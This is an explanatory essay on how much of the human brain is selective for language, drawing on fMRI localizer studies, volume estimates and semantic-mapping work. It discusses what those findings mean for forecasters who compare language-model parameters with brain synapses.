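# How much of the brain does language, and what that means for comparing brains with models

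## The question and the ideas it needs

In most people, language depends on a set of brain areas on the outer side of the left frontal and temporal lobes, roughly behind the temple and above the ear. Neuroscientists have argued since the nineteenth century about how much of the rest of the brain takes part. In *The Extended Language Network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter responds to language and to little else, while other researchers hold that language uses most of the brain. The question matters to people who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). They often compare the size of an AI system with the size of the brain, and when the system mainly produces text, they have to decide which brain tissue to compare it with.

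That decision changes the answer a great deal. PaLM, a language model that Google announced in 2022, has about 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Beren Millidge's *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) estimates that the brain's language areas have 400 to 700 billion synapses, the connections between neurons, which makes PaLM look about human-sized. Millidge puts the whole brain at the equivalent of 10 to 30 trillion parameters, roughly 20 to 55 times as many as PaLM has. A half-joking post on the forum LessWrong, *gpt 175bee*, compares PaLM to a chinchilla, a small South American rodent, which it says has about as many synapses as PaLM has parameters.

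Millidge's two comparisons both treat one synapse as equivalent to one parameter and differ only in which tissue they count. An anchor is a biological quantity that a forecaster uses to estimate what an AI system needs in order to match people. A whole-brain anchor counts all of the brain's resources, while a task-specific anchor counts only the tissue that does the task in question. For PaLM, the two anchors differ by a factor of between 10 and 100.

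### Why forecasters use the brain

Forecasters turn to the brain because it is the only known system with the full range of human abilities. Millidge loosely calls it "our sole example of an AGI", or artificial general intelligence. It proves that some arrangement of neurons and synapses, in roughly the numbers the brain has, is enough to produce those abilities.

It doesn't prove that so many are required. A machine might need fewer or more, depending on whether it learns better or worse than the brain. Millidge leaves open which is true of present machines, because nobody knows how the brain works out which synapses to change. The brain also does many jobs at once. Millidge says it would look to a machine-learning engineer like 10 to 15 semi-independent models, each one to ten times the size of PaLM, with very fast links between them. Only some of those models have much to do with language.

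### Neurons, parameters and operations

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells, and a synapse is a junction where one neuron affects another. Learning changes the strength of synapses, which is why people compare them with parameters. AtlanticOER's *Appendix*, a reference table in an open neuroscience textbook, lists 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion synapses in the brain. Millidge estimates far fewer synapses because he assumes 1,000 per neuron, the bottom of a published range that runs to 10,000. By the textbook's count, the brain has nearly 280 times as many synapses as PaLM has parameters, which makes the puzzle worse.

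Grey matter is the tissue that holds most of the cell bodies and synapses. White matter is mostly long fibres that carry signals between brain areas. The largest part of the brain is the cerebrum, which has left and right hemispheres, and the folded sheet of grey matter on its surface is the cortex. Anatomists divide the cortex into the frontal lobe at the front, the parietal lobe behind it, the temporal lobe at the side and the occipital lobe at the back. The cerebrum also has smaller clumps of grey matter below the cortex, such as the hippocampus, which memory depends on. The cerebellum sits under the back of the cerebrum, and the brainstem connects the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. Wolna and colleagues calculate percentages of grey matter out of the total in the whole brain, including the cerebellum and brainstem.

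The relative size of a brain region also depends on whether we count neurons or synapses. By the count Millidge uses, the cerebellum has 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But most of those are tiny cells with about five synapses each, so he estimates that the cerebellum has at most a trillion parameters, against 16 trillion for the cortex. By synapses, it is about as big as one large region of cortex.

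A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text from the text before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to improve its predictions on a vast quantity of writing. Afterwards the parameters normally stay fixed, and the model produces text by predicting one token, adding it to the end and predicting again.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of them a computer performs per second. In a plain language model, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model of PaLM's size needs roughly a trillion FLOP per token. The number of parameters measures how much a model can store, and FLOP/s measures how fast the hardware must run. Forecasters look for a counterpart to each in the brain. Synapses are only a loose match for parameters. They are noisy and probably hold only a few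 bits each, as Millidge points out, but they can change on a fast and a slow timescale at once, which ordinary parameters cannot.

### What functional MRI measures

Most of what researchers know about language areas in healthy people comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI. Ordinary MRI gives a still picture of the brain. Stanford's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026) compares fMRI to a video of the brain's blood flow.

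The scanner detects neurons firing only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active neurons use more oxygen, and nearby blood vessels respond by delivering more than enough blood to replace it. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025) describes classic experiments on sensory areas in which blood flow rose about two to four times as much as oxygen use. The extra blood washes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in blood, after it has released its oxygen. Deoxygenated haemoglobin weakens the scanner's signal, so the signal rises when there is less of it. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for "blood-oxygenation-level-dependent".

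The picture is made up of small blocks called voxels. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that each may hold a million or so brain cells. On the newer of the scanner settings that Wolna and colleagues used, a voxel was a cube 2 millimetres on each side, and the scanner imaged the whole brain every two seconds. Their volunteers read a word every 450 milliseconds, so about four words went by between one image and the next.

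Researchers work around the slowness by comparing whole blocks of time. In that experiment, volunteers alternated between reading sentences for 18 seconds and reading lists of pronounceable nonwords for 18 seconds. Both conditions involve seeing letters and staying awake, but only the sentences have meaning, so any area more active for the sentences is a candidate language area. A short task like this is called a localizer. Researchers run it on each person separately because language areas differ in position and shape between people. Older studies usually lined up many brains and averaged them. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, blame this averaging for much of the field's confusion, because the same spot can belong to a language area in one person and an unrelated neighbouring area in another, and the average mixes the two.

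The fMRI signal has weaknesses that localizers don't fix. Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, argues that they come from how the brain's circuits work, so a better scanner won't remove them. The signal tracks an area's input and internal processing more closely than its output. In recordings from the visual system of monkeys, Logothetis and co-workers found full-sized blood responses where neurons had stopped firing entirely. The signal can rise with inhibition as well as excitation. Logothetis also argues that its size can't be used to compare two regions, or two tasks in one region, because it depends on how many neurons take part, and a task handled by a few scattered neurons may barely register.

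This last objection applies directly to language, because the claim that an area is specialised for language rests on comparing tasks within one region. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the main language areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to any of the other tasks they list. A moderate distortion wouldn't erase a gap that large. But a region that gives half the signal during a task is not necessarily doing half the work, so a forecaster who wants to count working synapses should not assume that it is.

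More recently, Epp and colleagues found that in about 40% of voxels whose signal changed significantly during various tasks, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction from what the standard reading of the signal implies. The mismatch was strongest in the default mode network, a set of areas that are most active when a person is at rest. Those areas lie outside the language network, so the finding probably weakens claims about what the rest of the brain contributes to following a story more than it weakens claims about the language areas.

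### Language and its neighbours

People can hear, repeat, read aloud and write the nonword "blork", an example from Fedorenko and colleagues, though it means nothing. The brain areas for speech sounds, mouth movements and letter shapes can therefore handle "blork" as fully as a real word, and scans support this. The speech perception area, on the upper side of the temporal lobe in both hemispheres, responds as strongly to a language the listener doesn't know as to a familiar one. An area for recognising written words responds about equally to real words and to strings of letters.

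Fedorenko thinks Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, plans mouth movements, although generations of textbooks presented it as the seat of language production. In Quanta Magazine's *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language*, she says it would be just as active if she were talking nonsense. The confusion arises partly because researchers have used the name for a region that different people draw differently and that contains several areas with different jobs.

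The language network is the set of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that respond to language whether a person hears it, reads it or sees it signed. They respond most to sentences, less to lists of unconnected words and least to nonwords. The "core" network consists of five areas in the left hemisphere. The "extended" network adds their right-hemisphere counterparts and some other small areas, a few of them in the cerebellum.

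Thinking about what someone has said involves other brain networks. In an example from Fedorenko and colleagues, the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas active in many kinds of difficult task, responds both to the sum "601 – 3 + 2" and to the same sum spelled out in words, while the language network responds only to the spelled-out version. The theory of mind network becomes active when people consider what somebody else believes, whether they learn of it from a story or a silent film. The default mode network tracks a situation over minutes, in films as well as in text. Fedorenko told Quanta Magazine that the language network handles chunks of eight to ten words at most. It responds as strongly to a string of unrelated sentences as to a connected paragraph, so following a plot must depend largely on other areas.

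The answer depends partly on what we count as language. Linguists include the way sentences join into a conversation, but Fedorenko and colleagues concede that the language network, as they define it, doesn't support this. They draw the network's boundary according to how brain tissue behaves. Someone who starts from everything people do with language will draw a wider one.

### Four senses of "doing" language

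"You don't need that much of the brain to do language," Fedorenko said in an MIT news story. Whether that is right depends on what "do" means, and it can mean at least four things.

Tissue may simply be *active* while a person uses language. Even this requires a comparison, because the brain is always active. Wolna and colleagues call an area language-responsive if it is more active for meaningful language than for a matched meaningless input, in both reading and listening, and also more active than when the person stares at a fixation mark on an otherwise blank screen. The second comparison matters because an area can respond more strongly to one kind of sentence than to another while staying below its resting level for both.

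Tissue is *selective* for language if it responds to language and is much less active during tasks that aren't linguistic. The strength of the evidence for selectivity depends on which other tasks researchers tested. Wolna and colleagues used one, in which volunteers had to remember which squares of a grid had flashed blue, and they acknowledge that some of their selective areas may also respond to music or gestures. The five core areas have remained selective across a far longer series of tests, including arithmetic, music, computer code and faces.

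Tissue may be *necessary* for language, meaning that damaging it or interfering with it impairs language. The usual evidence is aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language after brain damage. This criterion can count too much tissue or too little. A person who loses the hearing areas of the cortex can't follow speech but may read perfectly well, so those areas are necessary for understanding speech but not for language in general. People also often recover quickly from a small injury inside the language network, which Fedorenko and colleagues take as a sign of redundancy. Tissue can therefore contribute to language without being necessary for it.

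Finally, tissue may be *sufficient*, meaning it could do the job with no help. This is the hardest sense to test, because nobody has watched a language network operate without the rest of a brain around it. It is also the sense closest to what a forecaster wants to know, which is how much tissue would be enough to do what a language model does. Scans provide evidence of activity and selectivity, and injuries provide evidence of necessity. Such evidence can support the description of the network by Cory Shain, a linguist at Stanford, as "selective and necessary for language", but neither property implies that the network is sufficient.

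### A reader and a face

*What does it mean to understand language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2025) offers a good case for trying out these distinctions. In *The Grapes of Wrath*, John Steinbeck describes a man of about thirty with dark brown eyes, high cheekbones and a long upper lip stretched over his protruding teeth. Many readers will picture his face. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex on the underside of the temporal lobe, responds much more to faces than to other objects. If it becomes active as a reader reaches this passage, is it doing language?

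The face area can become active when an experimenter tells people to imagine a face, but Casto and colleagues regard it as an open question whether this happens during ordinary reading. In another fMRI experiment, *Neural Mechanisms of Bidirectional Visuo‐Linguistic Transformation in Interactive Communication*, the fusiform gyrus was active on both sides of the brain when people put images into words and when they formed images from words. This is only suggestive, because the volunteers were visualising on purpose and the face area is only part of the fusiform gyrus.

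Selectivity is easier to judge. The face area responds to photographs of faces that contain no words, so it isn't selective for language, even if it is active during the passage. The language areas, in turn, respond little to faces.

Whether a brain area is necessary for reading depends on what the reader has to achieve. There is no reason to think that a reader without a working face area would lose the grammar of Steinbeck's sentences or the meaning of "cheekbones", but such a reader might still miss something. Casto and colleagues distinguish between shallow understanding, which the language network supplies using its knowledge of how words go together, and deep understanding, which they think requires other areas to build a model of the thing described. If they are right, the face area is the obvious candidate when the thing described is a face. They admit that strong evidence for their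 hypothesis so far covers very few systems, most clearly the one for thinking about other people's minds.

The face area isn't sufficient, because it can't read. Its activity wouldn't guarantee that the reader had pictured the man either, because people can try to form an image from a description and fail. A better question is whether the language network is sufficient. The network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", Noam Chomsky's famous example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense, as to sensible sentences. If Casto and colleagues are right, it could provide the gist of Steinbeck's description, but the man's face would have to come from elsewhere in the brain.

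The four senses also give different amounts of tissue for the same page of a book. If the face area does respond to vivid description, a count of active tissue would include it for a reader who stops to picture the man, but might leave it out for one who skims for the plot. A count of language-selective tissue would be the same for both readers.

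## The tissue that responds to language and to little else

Much of the evidence on how much tissue is selective for language comes from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT, and most of that evidence relies on one short localizer. A volunteer in the scanner reads 48 sentences of twelve words each, one word at a time, and 48 lists of twelve nonwords. After each sentence or list, a drawing of a hand appears and the volunteer presses a button, which helps them stay alert. The task lasts about twelve minutes, and the sentences take up less than five of them.

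### From a scan to a map of one person

The analysis first predicts the signal from a voxel that responded only to sentences, and from one that responded only to nonwords, allowing for the few seconds by which blood flow lags behind neural activity. A statistical model then estimates how much of each predicted pattern the real signal contains, after removing slow drifts and the effects of head movement. The difference between the two estimates, divided by its standard error, is the voxel's t-value. A high t-value means that the voxel responded more strongly to sentences than to nonwords, by a larger margin than noise would usually produce.

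That gives a speckled map of one brain. To compare people, researchers also need to know which patch in one person corresponds to which patch in another. Wolna and colleagues worked this out as follows:

1. For each of 706 native English speakers, they marked the fifth of the brain's voxels that most favoured sentences.
2. They laid the 706 maps over one another in a standard brain space and calculated, at each point, the share of people with a marked voxel there. They discarded points where the share was below 10%.
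3. An algorithm divided the resulting landscape into its separate hills. It found 27 hills of at least 1.2 cubic centimetres (cm³), which served as search regions.
4. Within each search region, they took the 10% of voxels that most favoured sentences in a given person as that person's own language area.

The search regions are the same for everyone, but the areas inside them vary from person to person. Researchers use the group data only to decide roughly where to look, and then use each person's own scan to find the areas.

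The fourth step has an obvious trap. If we pick the voxels with the strongest response, they will look strong in the data we used to pick them, even if the response was partly luck. So the researchers pick the voxels using one half of a person's scan and measure the response in the other half. (Critics also make a broader charge of circularity, that the method finds only what its designers already count as language.)

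The result doesn't seem to depend much on the details of the task. According to *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization*, a study of how the network develops in children, earlier work showed that the localizer gives stable results across materials, languages and control conditions, and for both reading and listening. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) report in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* that the network's response to sentences is also stable when the volunteers' task changes.

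### What averaging does to the map

Older studies averaged many brains, which mixes language areas in some people with neighbouring areas in others and can give misleading results.

Suppose that a point in the brain lies in a language area in six people out of ten, and in a multiple demand area in the other four. Multiple demand areas respond to difficult tasks of many kinds. In each person, the tissue at that point has a response of 2 to its own kind of task and 0 to the other. The group average is then 1.2 for language and 0.8 for difficult tasks. A researcher who sees only the average will conclude that the area is general-purpose with a mild preference for language, although none of the ten people has such an area there.

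Real brains differ enough for this to happen. In the overlap map that Wolna and colleagues built, no voxel was marked in more than 78% of people. *Individual differences in the language task-evoked and resting-state functional networks* reports that networks vary more between people in the higher-level association areas, which include the language areas and combine information from several senses, than in the areas that first process sights and sounds.

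Some clear examples of language-selective tissue are in the frontal lobe. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* describes patches of the language network in the middle of territory that group maps assign to a different network. In the four of ten volunteers who had them, the patches responded to language and not to a spatial memory task, while adjacent tissue did the opposite. In the other six, the same locations showed no preference for language. *Using neuroanatomical features to predict receptive language selectivity in middle frontal gyrus* (Belisle, Stephen and Perrachione, 2025) describes a language area toward the back of the frontal lobe that is prominent in individual brains but often missing from group averages because its position varies so much from person to person.

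Wolna and colleagues measured how much language selectivity is missed when the same voxels are used for every volunteer. They took three standard atlases, which divide the cortex into regions by anatomy or other general features, and tested each region twice, first with all its voxels and then with only each person's most language-responsive 10%. In the coarsest atlas, which has 72 regions, 11 regions counted as language-selective by the first method and 20 by the second. Whole regions also looked much less selective. In one region at the upper back of the left temporal lobe, the advantage of sentences over a hard memory task was 1.39 with all voxels and 2.80 with each person's most responsive ones.

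Counting regions in these same atlases can give a misleading picture of how much tissue language uses. Individually defined language areas turned up in 20 of the 72 regions of the coarsest atlas, 42 of 96 in the second and 95 of 380 in the finest, or between a quarter and nearly half of the regions. But most of the tissue in those regions isn't selective for language, so a map that colours in each whole region makes language look much more widespread than it is.

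### The search beyond the core

Fedorenko says she saw activity outside the classic areas early in her career and met "a huge amount of resistance" when she tried to include it in papers. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences quotes her as recalling that people told her to stick to the areas everyone already knew about. The 2026 study reanalyzed those scans with a looser threshold designed to detect small and weakly responsive areas.

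The study included 772 adults aged 18 to 81, with an average age of 27. All of them did the reading task, and 86 also listened to excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland*. Some excerpts were intact, and others were so degraded that nobody could make out the words, although the melody of the speech remained. Twenty of the 86 were native English speakers, and the other 66 heard the book in their own native languages.

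The grid memory task, which 489 of the volunteers did, tested for selectivity. Squares flashed on a grid of three rows and four columns. In the easy version four squares flashed, one at a time, and in the hard version eight flashed, two at a time. The volunteer then had to choose which of two grids showed the squares that had flashed. An area counted as selective if it responded reliably more to sentences or intact speech than to the hard version.

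Because the scanner picks up a weaker signal from deep in the brain, the researchers added 14 deep structures from a standard atlas, such as the hippocampus, to their 27 search regions. All ten search regions for the core areas and their right-hemisphere counterparts contained language-selective tissue. Among the other 17 search regions, 12 contained a responsive area and 10 of those areas were selective. The deep structures contributed five more responsive areas, four of them selective. In total that makes 17 responsive areas outside the core and its counterparts, of which 14 are selective. (It's a coincidence that the number 17 comes up twice.)

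The 14 selective areas are scattered widely:

- In the temporal lobes, there is one at each tip and another on the underside of the left lobe.
- On the inner surfaces of the hemispheres, where the two halves of the brain face each other, there are three toward the front and one in the left parietal lobe.
- The cerebellum has three.
- The hippocampus and the amygdala, a small structure best known for its part in emotion, each have one on both sides.

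Three of the responsive areas failed the selectivity test, two in the right cerebellum and one in the left thalamus, a deep structure that passes signals between other parts of the brain.

The search rejected two groups of regions, and Wolna and colleagues conclude that neither processes language. Three regions in the occipital lobe, which mainly handles vision, had a weak preference for written sentences over nonwords, mostly because nonwords pushed their activity further below its resting level. They showed no such preference in listening. Two structures in the basal ganglia, a group of clusters of neurons deep in the brain that are involved in movement, also responded slightly to reading and not to listening. The conclusion is reasonable for the occipital regions but a little less secure for the basal ganglia, because their signal is weak to begin with and the listening test had about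 a ninth as many volunteers as the reading test.

### How much tissue it is

To estimate the size of the network, the researchers counted the voxels in each person that responded more strongly to sentences than to nonwords (p < 0.001). A voxel with no real difference in response would pass this threshold about once in a thousand tries. The count included only voxels inside the 20 search regions that contained a selective area, which excludes the hippocampus and amygdala. The network averaged 22.1 cm³, about the size of a large strawberry.

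Most of the language-responsive tissue is in the core. The five left-hemisphere areas take up 15.2 cm³ and their right-hemisphere counterparts 3.6 cm³. By subtraction, the other ten areas together take up only 3.3 cm³. Including them spreads the network over much more of the brain but increases its volume by less than a fifth.

The total depends partly on where the researchers set the threshold. Voxels that pass by chance add little, since the search regions contain about 31,000 voxels and only around 31 of them, or a quarter of a cubic centimetre, should pass by luck. Missed voxels are a bigger worry, because whether a voxel's preference is detectable depends on how much data there is. If volunteers had read for an hour instead of five minutes, weaker voxels would have passed too, and the network would have seemed larger although nothing in the brain had changed.

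The other method, which takes the top 10% of voxels in each search region, avoids this problem but fixes the total volume in advance. In the December 2025 preprint, Wolna and colleagues also reported a volume of 25.1 cm³ using this method. The 20 search regions have a combined volume of 251 cm³, so the result would be 25.1 cm³ however the brains responded. Taking the top 20% would have given 50 cm³. The table compares the two methods, using a tenth of each search region's published size for the second.

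| Part of the network | Voxels passing p < 0.001 | Top 10% of each search region |
|---|---|---|
| Five core areas, left hemisphere | 15.2 cm³ | 13.3 cm³ |
| Their right-hemisphere counterparts | 3.6 cm³ | 5.6 cm³ |
| Ten further selective areas | 3.3 cm³ | 6.1 cm³ |
| Total | 22.1 cm³ | 25.1 cm³ |

The totals are close, but this is weak confirmation because the 10% cutoff was a choice. The researchers' finding that selectivity for language drops steeply once they include voxels beyond the top 10% is better support. The breakdown also differs, with the fixed rule giving the right hemisphere and the ten further areas nearly twice as much tissue as the significance test does, because it counts a tenth of their search regions even in people whose response there is faint.

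The count also leaves some tissue out. Including a tenth of the hippocampus and amygdala on both sides would add about 1.7 cm³. In the finest of the three atlases, nine regions with language-selective tissue lay almost or entirely outside the search regions. But the researchers blurred the scans slightly before analysing them, as is usual, which can make a small active patch look bigger.

### A percentage of what?

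The 3.5% figure doesn't match the numbers published with it. If the language network's 22.1 cm³ is 3.5% of the grey matter, the average person has about 630 cm³ of grey matter. In the preprint, Wolna and colleagues gave an average of 1,539 cm³, which would make the language network 1.4%. In the published version, they replaced the 1,539 cm³ with two other figures but kept the 3.5%.

The two new figures differ because the standard brain template is larger than a typical brain. Average grey matter volume is 748 cm³ in the original scans and 942 cm³ after software stretches them to fit the template, and neither volume gives 3.5%.

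| Total to divide by | What it is | 22.1 cm³ as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,539 cm³ | Grey matter as stated in the preprint | 1.4% |
| 942 cm³ | Grey matter after stretching, published version | 2.3% |
| 748 cm³ | Grey matter before stretching, published version | 3.0% |
| About 630 cm³ | The total that 3.5% requires | 3.5% |
| About 440 cm³ | The total that 5% requires | 5% |

The 2.3% figure is the most defensible of these. The researchers measured the 22.1 cm³ in stretched brains, so it should be divided by the stretched total, not by the unstretched total of 748 cm³. If the language areas stretch about as much as everything else, their real volume is nearer 17.5 cm³, which is also 2.3% of the unstretched total.

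The gap would remain even if the 3.5% were an average of each person's own percentage rather than the ratio of the two averages. Grey matter volume varies by only about 8% between people, so even if the people with the least grey matter always had the largest language networks, averaging this way would raise the figure only to about 2.5%.

The preprint's much larger total probably came from a cruder measurement. For the preprint, the researchers used a grey matter mask, which typically counts a voxel as either in or out. For the published version, they added up the probability that each voxel was grey matter, so a voxel on the border counted only in part. They still counted every language voxel in full, including any that were partly white matter, so 2.3% may be slightly too high.

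In the abstract of an earlier preprint, Wolna and colleagues put the network at about 1.2% of the brain's volume, including white matter. The news story from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences puts it at about 5% of the brain's total volume. That can't be right, because it would require a brain of about 440 cm³, smaller than the grey matter alone. The story also attributes the 5% to the 17 additional areas, but the strawberry-sized volume includes the core. The error most likely comes from the published abstract, which says that the network makes up less than 5% of grey matter. That is true on any of the paper's own figures.

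Forecasters should use absolute volumes where they can, and otherwise a share of grey matter between 2% and 3.5%. These uncertainties don't change the conclusion that the tissue is small.

### How selective is it?

Wolna and colleagues acknowledge that the grid memory task alone is a weak test of selectivity. Their criterion also counts areas as selective even if they barely favour language. In the finest atlas, the advantage of sentences over the memory task ranged from 0.05 to 2.67 in the areas that passed.

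The core areas have passed a much longer series of tests, which Fedorenko and colleagues reviewed in 2024. Arithmetic, music and computer code are good comparisons because each shares something with language. Arithmetic and code combine symbols according to rules, and music unfolds over time in structured phrases. Anna Ivanova, a co-author of the review, and colleagues reported in 2020 that people understand computer code mainly with general-purpose areas. If the core areas processed any structured sequence, code should have engaged them strongly.

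The further areas haven't been put through the same tests, and the first ones tested were less selective for language. *The cerebellar components of the human language network*, another study from Fedorenko's laboratory, identified four areas in the cerebellum that respond to both written and spoken language, and tested them against a varied set of non-linguistic tasks in 732 people. The comparisons included a memory task, music, and videos of faces and bodies, according to The Transmitter's *Cerebellum responds to language like cortical areas*. Only one of the four areas was selective. The search by Wolna and colleagues, which used only the grid task, had classed three cerebellar areas as selective.

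Some of the other newly found areas also seem likely to turn out to respond to things besides language when researchers test them properly. This would have little effect on the total volume. Even if all ten of the further areas in the 22.1 cm³ responded to other things, the total would fall only to 18.8 cm³. But it would weaken the claim that the selective network is spread across almost every major part of the brain.

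An area that fails the test may still do something useful for language. Fedorenko suggests that areas responding to language and to other tasks could be combining information from different systems. They may also only look mixed, because the scanner records one unselective response when two specialised groups of neurons sit side by side in one voxel. Recordings from electrodes inside the skull show that the language network does have structure on this small scale. *The internal architecture of language*, a web page from Fedorenko's laboratory, EvLab, describes three kinds of response that are interleaved across the language areas and that functional MRI has trouble telling apart. They seem to correspond to handling shorter or longer stretches of text.

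The same page mentions an area that the laboratory originally counted as part of the left-hemisphere network but now discusses among the areas that differ from it. Defining the core is therefore partly a judgement about which areas behave alike, although the five that remain have very similar profiles.

### Finding the network without any language

Researchers can also look for the language network without using sentences and nonwords. Brain activity fluctuates constantly, even in someone lying still, and it tends to rise and fall together in areas that work together. By grouping areas with similar fluctuations, researchers can divide a person's brain into networks without deciding beforehand what any of them does.

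Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people, in a study that Stanford reported in August 2026. They first sorted the brain into networks by activity alone, ignoring what the volunteers had been doing in the scanner. One network responded strongly to language and to little else. They then repeated the analysis without the language tasks, using only data from other tasks, such as matching coloured squares on a grid, and found very nearly the same network in each person.

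The network reappears in data without any sentences, which counts against the suspicion that the localizer creates it by comparing sentences with nonwords. People may well talk to themselves in the scanner, so the network was probably not idle during the other tasks. But silent speech would only help the method find tissue that works together during language, which is what the localizer is supposed to identify.

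The data came from Fedorenko's own laboratory, but others have got similar results. *Intrinsic functional connectivity delineates transmodal language functions* (Salvo, Anderson and Braga, 2025), from Northwestern University, describes a network defined by these shared fluctuations that overlaps in detail with the areas active during reading. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* (Braga and co-workers, 2020) discusses several earlier analyses. One found a language network that included small regions along the midline of the brain, which resemble some of the areas that Wolna and colleagues later found with the localizer. Another found that a similar network responded when people listened to stories. Braga and co-workers attribute some of the confusion in the literature on the frontal lobe to distinct networks that lie next to each other and that group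 studies can't easily separate.

Agreement between the methods is good evidence of where the network is but weaker evidence of its size, because each network's size depends on how many networks the researchers divide the brain into.

### How much people differ

The volume of language-responsive tissue varies widely from person to person. By this measure the average is 22.1 cm³ and the standard deviation is 12.8 cm³. It would not be unusual for one person to have 9.3 cm³ and another to have 34.9 cm³, almost four times as much, since these are one standard deviation below and above the average. In the right-hemisphere counterparts the standard deviation (3.7 cm³) is larger than the average (3.6 cm³), so many people must have very little there while a few have much more.

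Some of this reflects how strongly one side of the brain dominates. *Exploring the Relationship Between White Matter Tracts and Resting-State Functional Language Lateralization* examined 618 people and classed the language network as left-sided in 78% and as spread over both sides in the other 22%. Nobody had a right-sided network, but the researchers traced each network outward from a point in the left frontal lobe, which may have tilted the result towards the left. Wolna and colleagues published a mirrored set of search regions for people whose language is mainly on the right. Their own volume estimates used the ordinary set, in which the core search regions are more than twice as large on the left as on the right, so they could miss a good part of the network in these people.

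Measurement must also account for some of the spread. About two thirds of the volunteers were scanned with an older setting that used voxels 4 millimetres thick, and the rest with voxels 2 millimetres thick. People also move, lose concentration or give a noisier signal. Any of these reduces the number of voxels that pass a fixed threshold, so a restless volunteer's language network will look small. The top-10% rule can't correct for this because it assigns everyone the same volume.

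Age doesn't seem to be a major cause of differences between people's language networks. *The language network ages well* (Billot, Jhingan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's layout, left-sidedness and selectivity are all preserved in older brains. Stanford's account of Shain and Fedorenko's work describes a network whose shape differs between people but stays very consistent within each person, whatever they are doing.

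We won't know how much of the fourfold range is real until someone scans the same people repeatedly and checks whether the small networks stay small. If most of it is real, people can read and listen fluently with anywhere from 9 to 35 cm³ of this tissue, and a forecaster can learn little from the average about how much tissue language requires. If most of it is noise, the low figures are mainly from scans that missed some of the tissue, and the true volume for a typical person is probably above 22 cm³ on the same stretched scale.

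## The evidence that language is spread across the brain

The localizer compares sentences in general with nonwords in general. Tissue that responds only to words about food, or only to words about other people, may barely register, because most of the 48 sentences are about something else. Researchers who think most of the brain takes part in language look for this tissue and find a lot of it.

### A map of word meanings

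Huth, de Heer and colleagues made the best-known map in *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016). Seven people, including Huth and de Heer, listened to more than two hours of autobiographical stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* while in a scanner. The researchers then worked out which topics made the signal rise or fall in each voxel of each person's cortex.

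The researchers first turned each word in the stories into a list of 985 numbers. Each number reflects how often the word appears within 15 words of one of 985 common English words, such as "above" and "mother", in a huge collection of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments. Words on related subjects have similar lists. The lists for "month" and "week" have a correlation of 0.74, compared with −0.22 for "month" and "tall".

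Next, a statistical model estimated how much each of the 985 numbers raised or lowered a voxel's signal over the following eight seconds. The model also accounted for how fast words and speech sounds arrived, so that a voxel that responded only to the pace of speech wouldn't seem to respond to its meaning. The volunteers then heard a new ten-minute story, and the researchers checked how well the model predicted each voxel's signal from the words alone.

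The predictions worked across large parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, about equally in the two hemispheres. Some areas responded more to words about people and relationships, and others to words about numbers, places or textures. The same word can appear in several areas. Rosen's *Mapping word meanings in the brain* gives the example of "top", which appeared in one area with clothing words and in another with numbers and measurements.

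Huth and colleagues divided the cortex into 320 areas, and 140 of them followed the meaning of the words significantly better than their pace and sounds. That is 44% of the areas, but the areas differ in size, and the paper doesn't report how much of the cortex the 140 cover. The usual figure for that share, "at least one-third", comes from a news release carried by Medical Xpress (2016). It is about ten times the share of grey matter that the localizer identifies.

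A voxel gets onto this map if the model predicts its signal better than chance, which is an easy test to pass. Over a ten-minute story, a correlation of 0.2 between the prediction and the signal is clearly significant, but it accounts for only 4% of the signal's ups and downs. (Some of the rest is noise that no model could predict.)

The experiment also didn't test how the brain responds to the same events presented without words. An area for thinking about families would respond to the family scenes in a story, but it might respond just as well to a silent film of them. Many of the mapped areas belong to the default mode network, and Huth and colleagues suggest that these areas may represent the same subjects during silent thought. Their atlas leaves out Broca's area because meaning wasn't uniquely good at predicting its signal. The atlas seems closer to a map of what stories are about than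 of the tissue that works out what sentences mean.

In PBS's *A new atlas maps word meanings in the brain*, David Poeppel, who studies language at New York University, calls the work "technically very savvy" but compares it to building a theory of the weather by pointing a video camera out of the window for seven hours.

### How averaging could hide most of the tissue

Much of the cortex follows the meaning of words, yet the localizer finds only a small part of it. *The entire brain, more or less, is at work*, a preprint that Aliko, Franch and colleagues updated in July 2025, offers an explanation. The title is a remark by the psychologist William James about anyone who uses language.

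The argument that language is spread across the brain starts from the ambiguity of language. The word "set" has more than 450 meanings, and no known feature of the sound wave reliably separates one speech sound from another. People resolve the ambiguity using context, including what they remember, what they can see and how the speaker's lips and hands move. The lips start to move 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound arrives, which gives visual and movement areas time to help predict it. Because the context is different every time, so is the brain tissue that processes it. On this view, visual and movement areas help to identify the words, rather than receiving the result afterwards.

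Averaging over many words would then hide most of this tissue. Suppose we play someone the words "kick", "lemon" and "thunder" and measure four patches of cortex. The invented numbers below are changes from each patch's resting level.

| Patch | "kick" | "lemon" | "thunder" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language area | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Leg movement area | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Taste area | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
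| Hearing area for natural sounds | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
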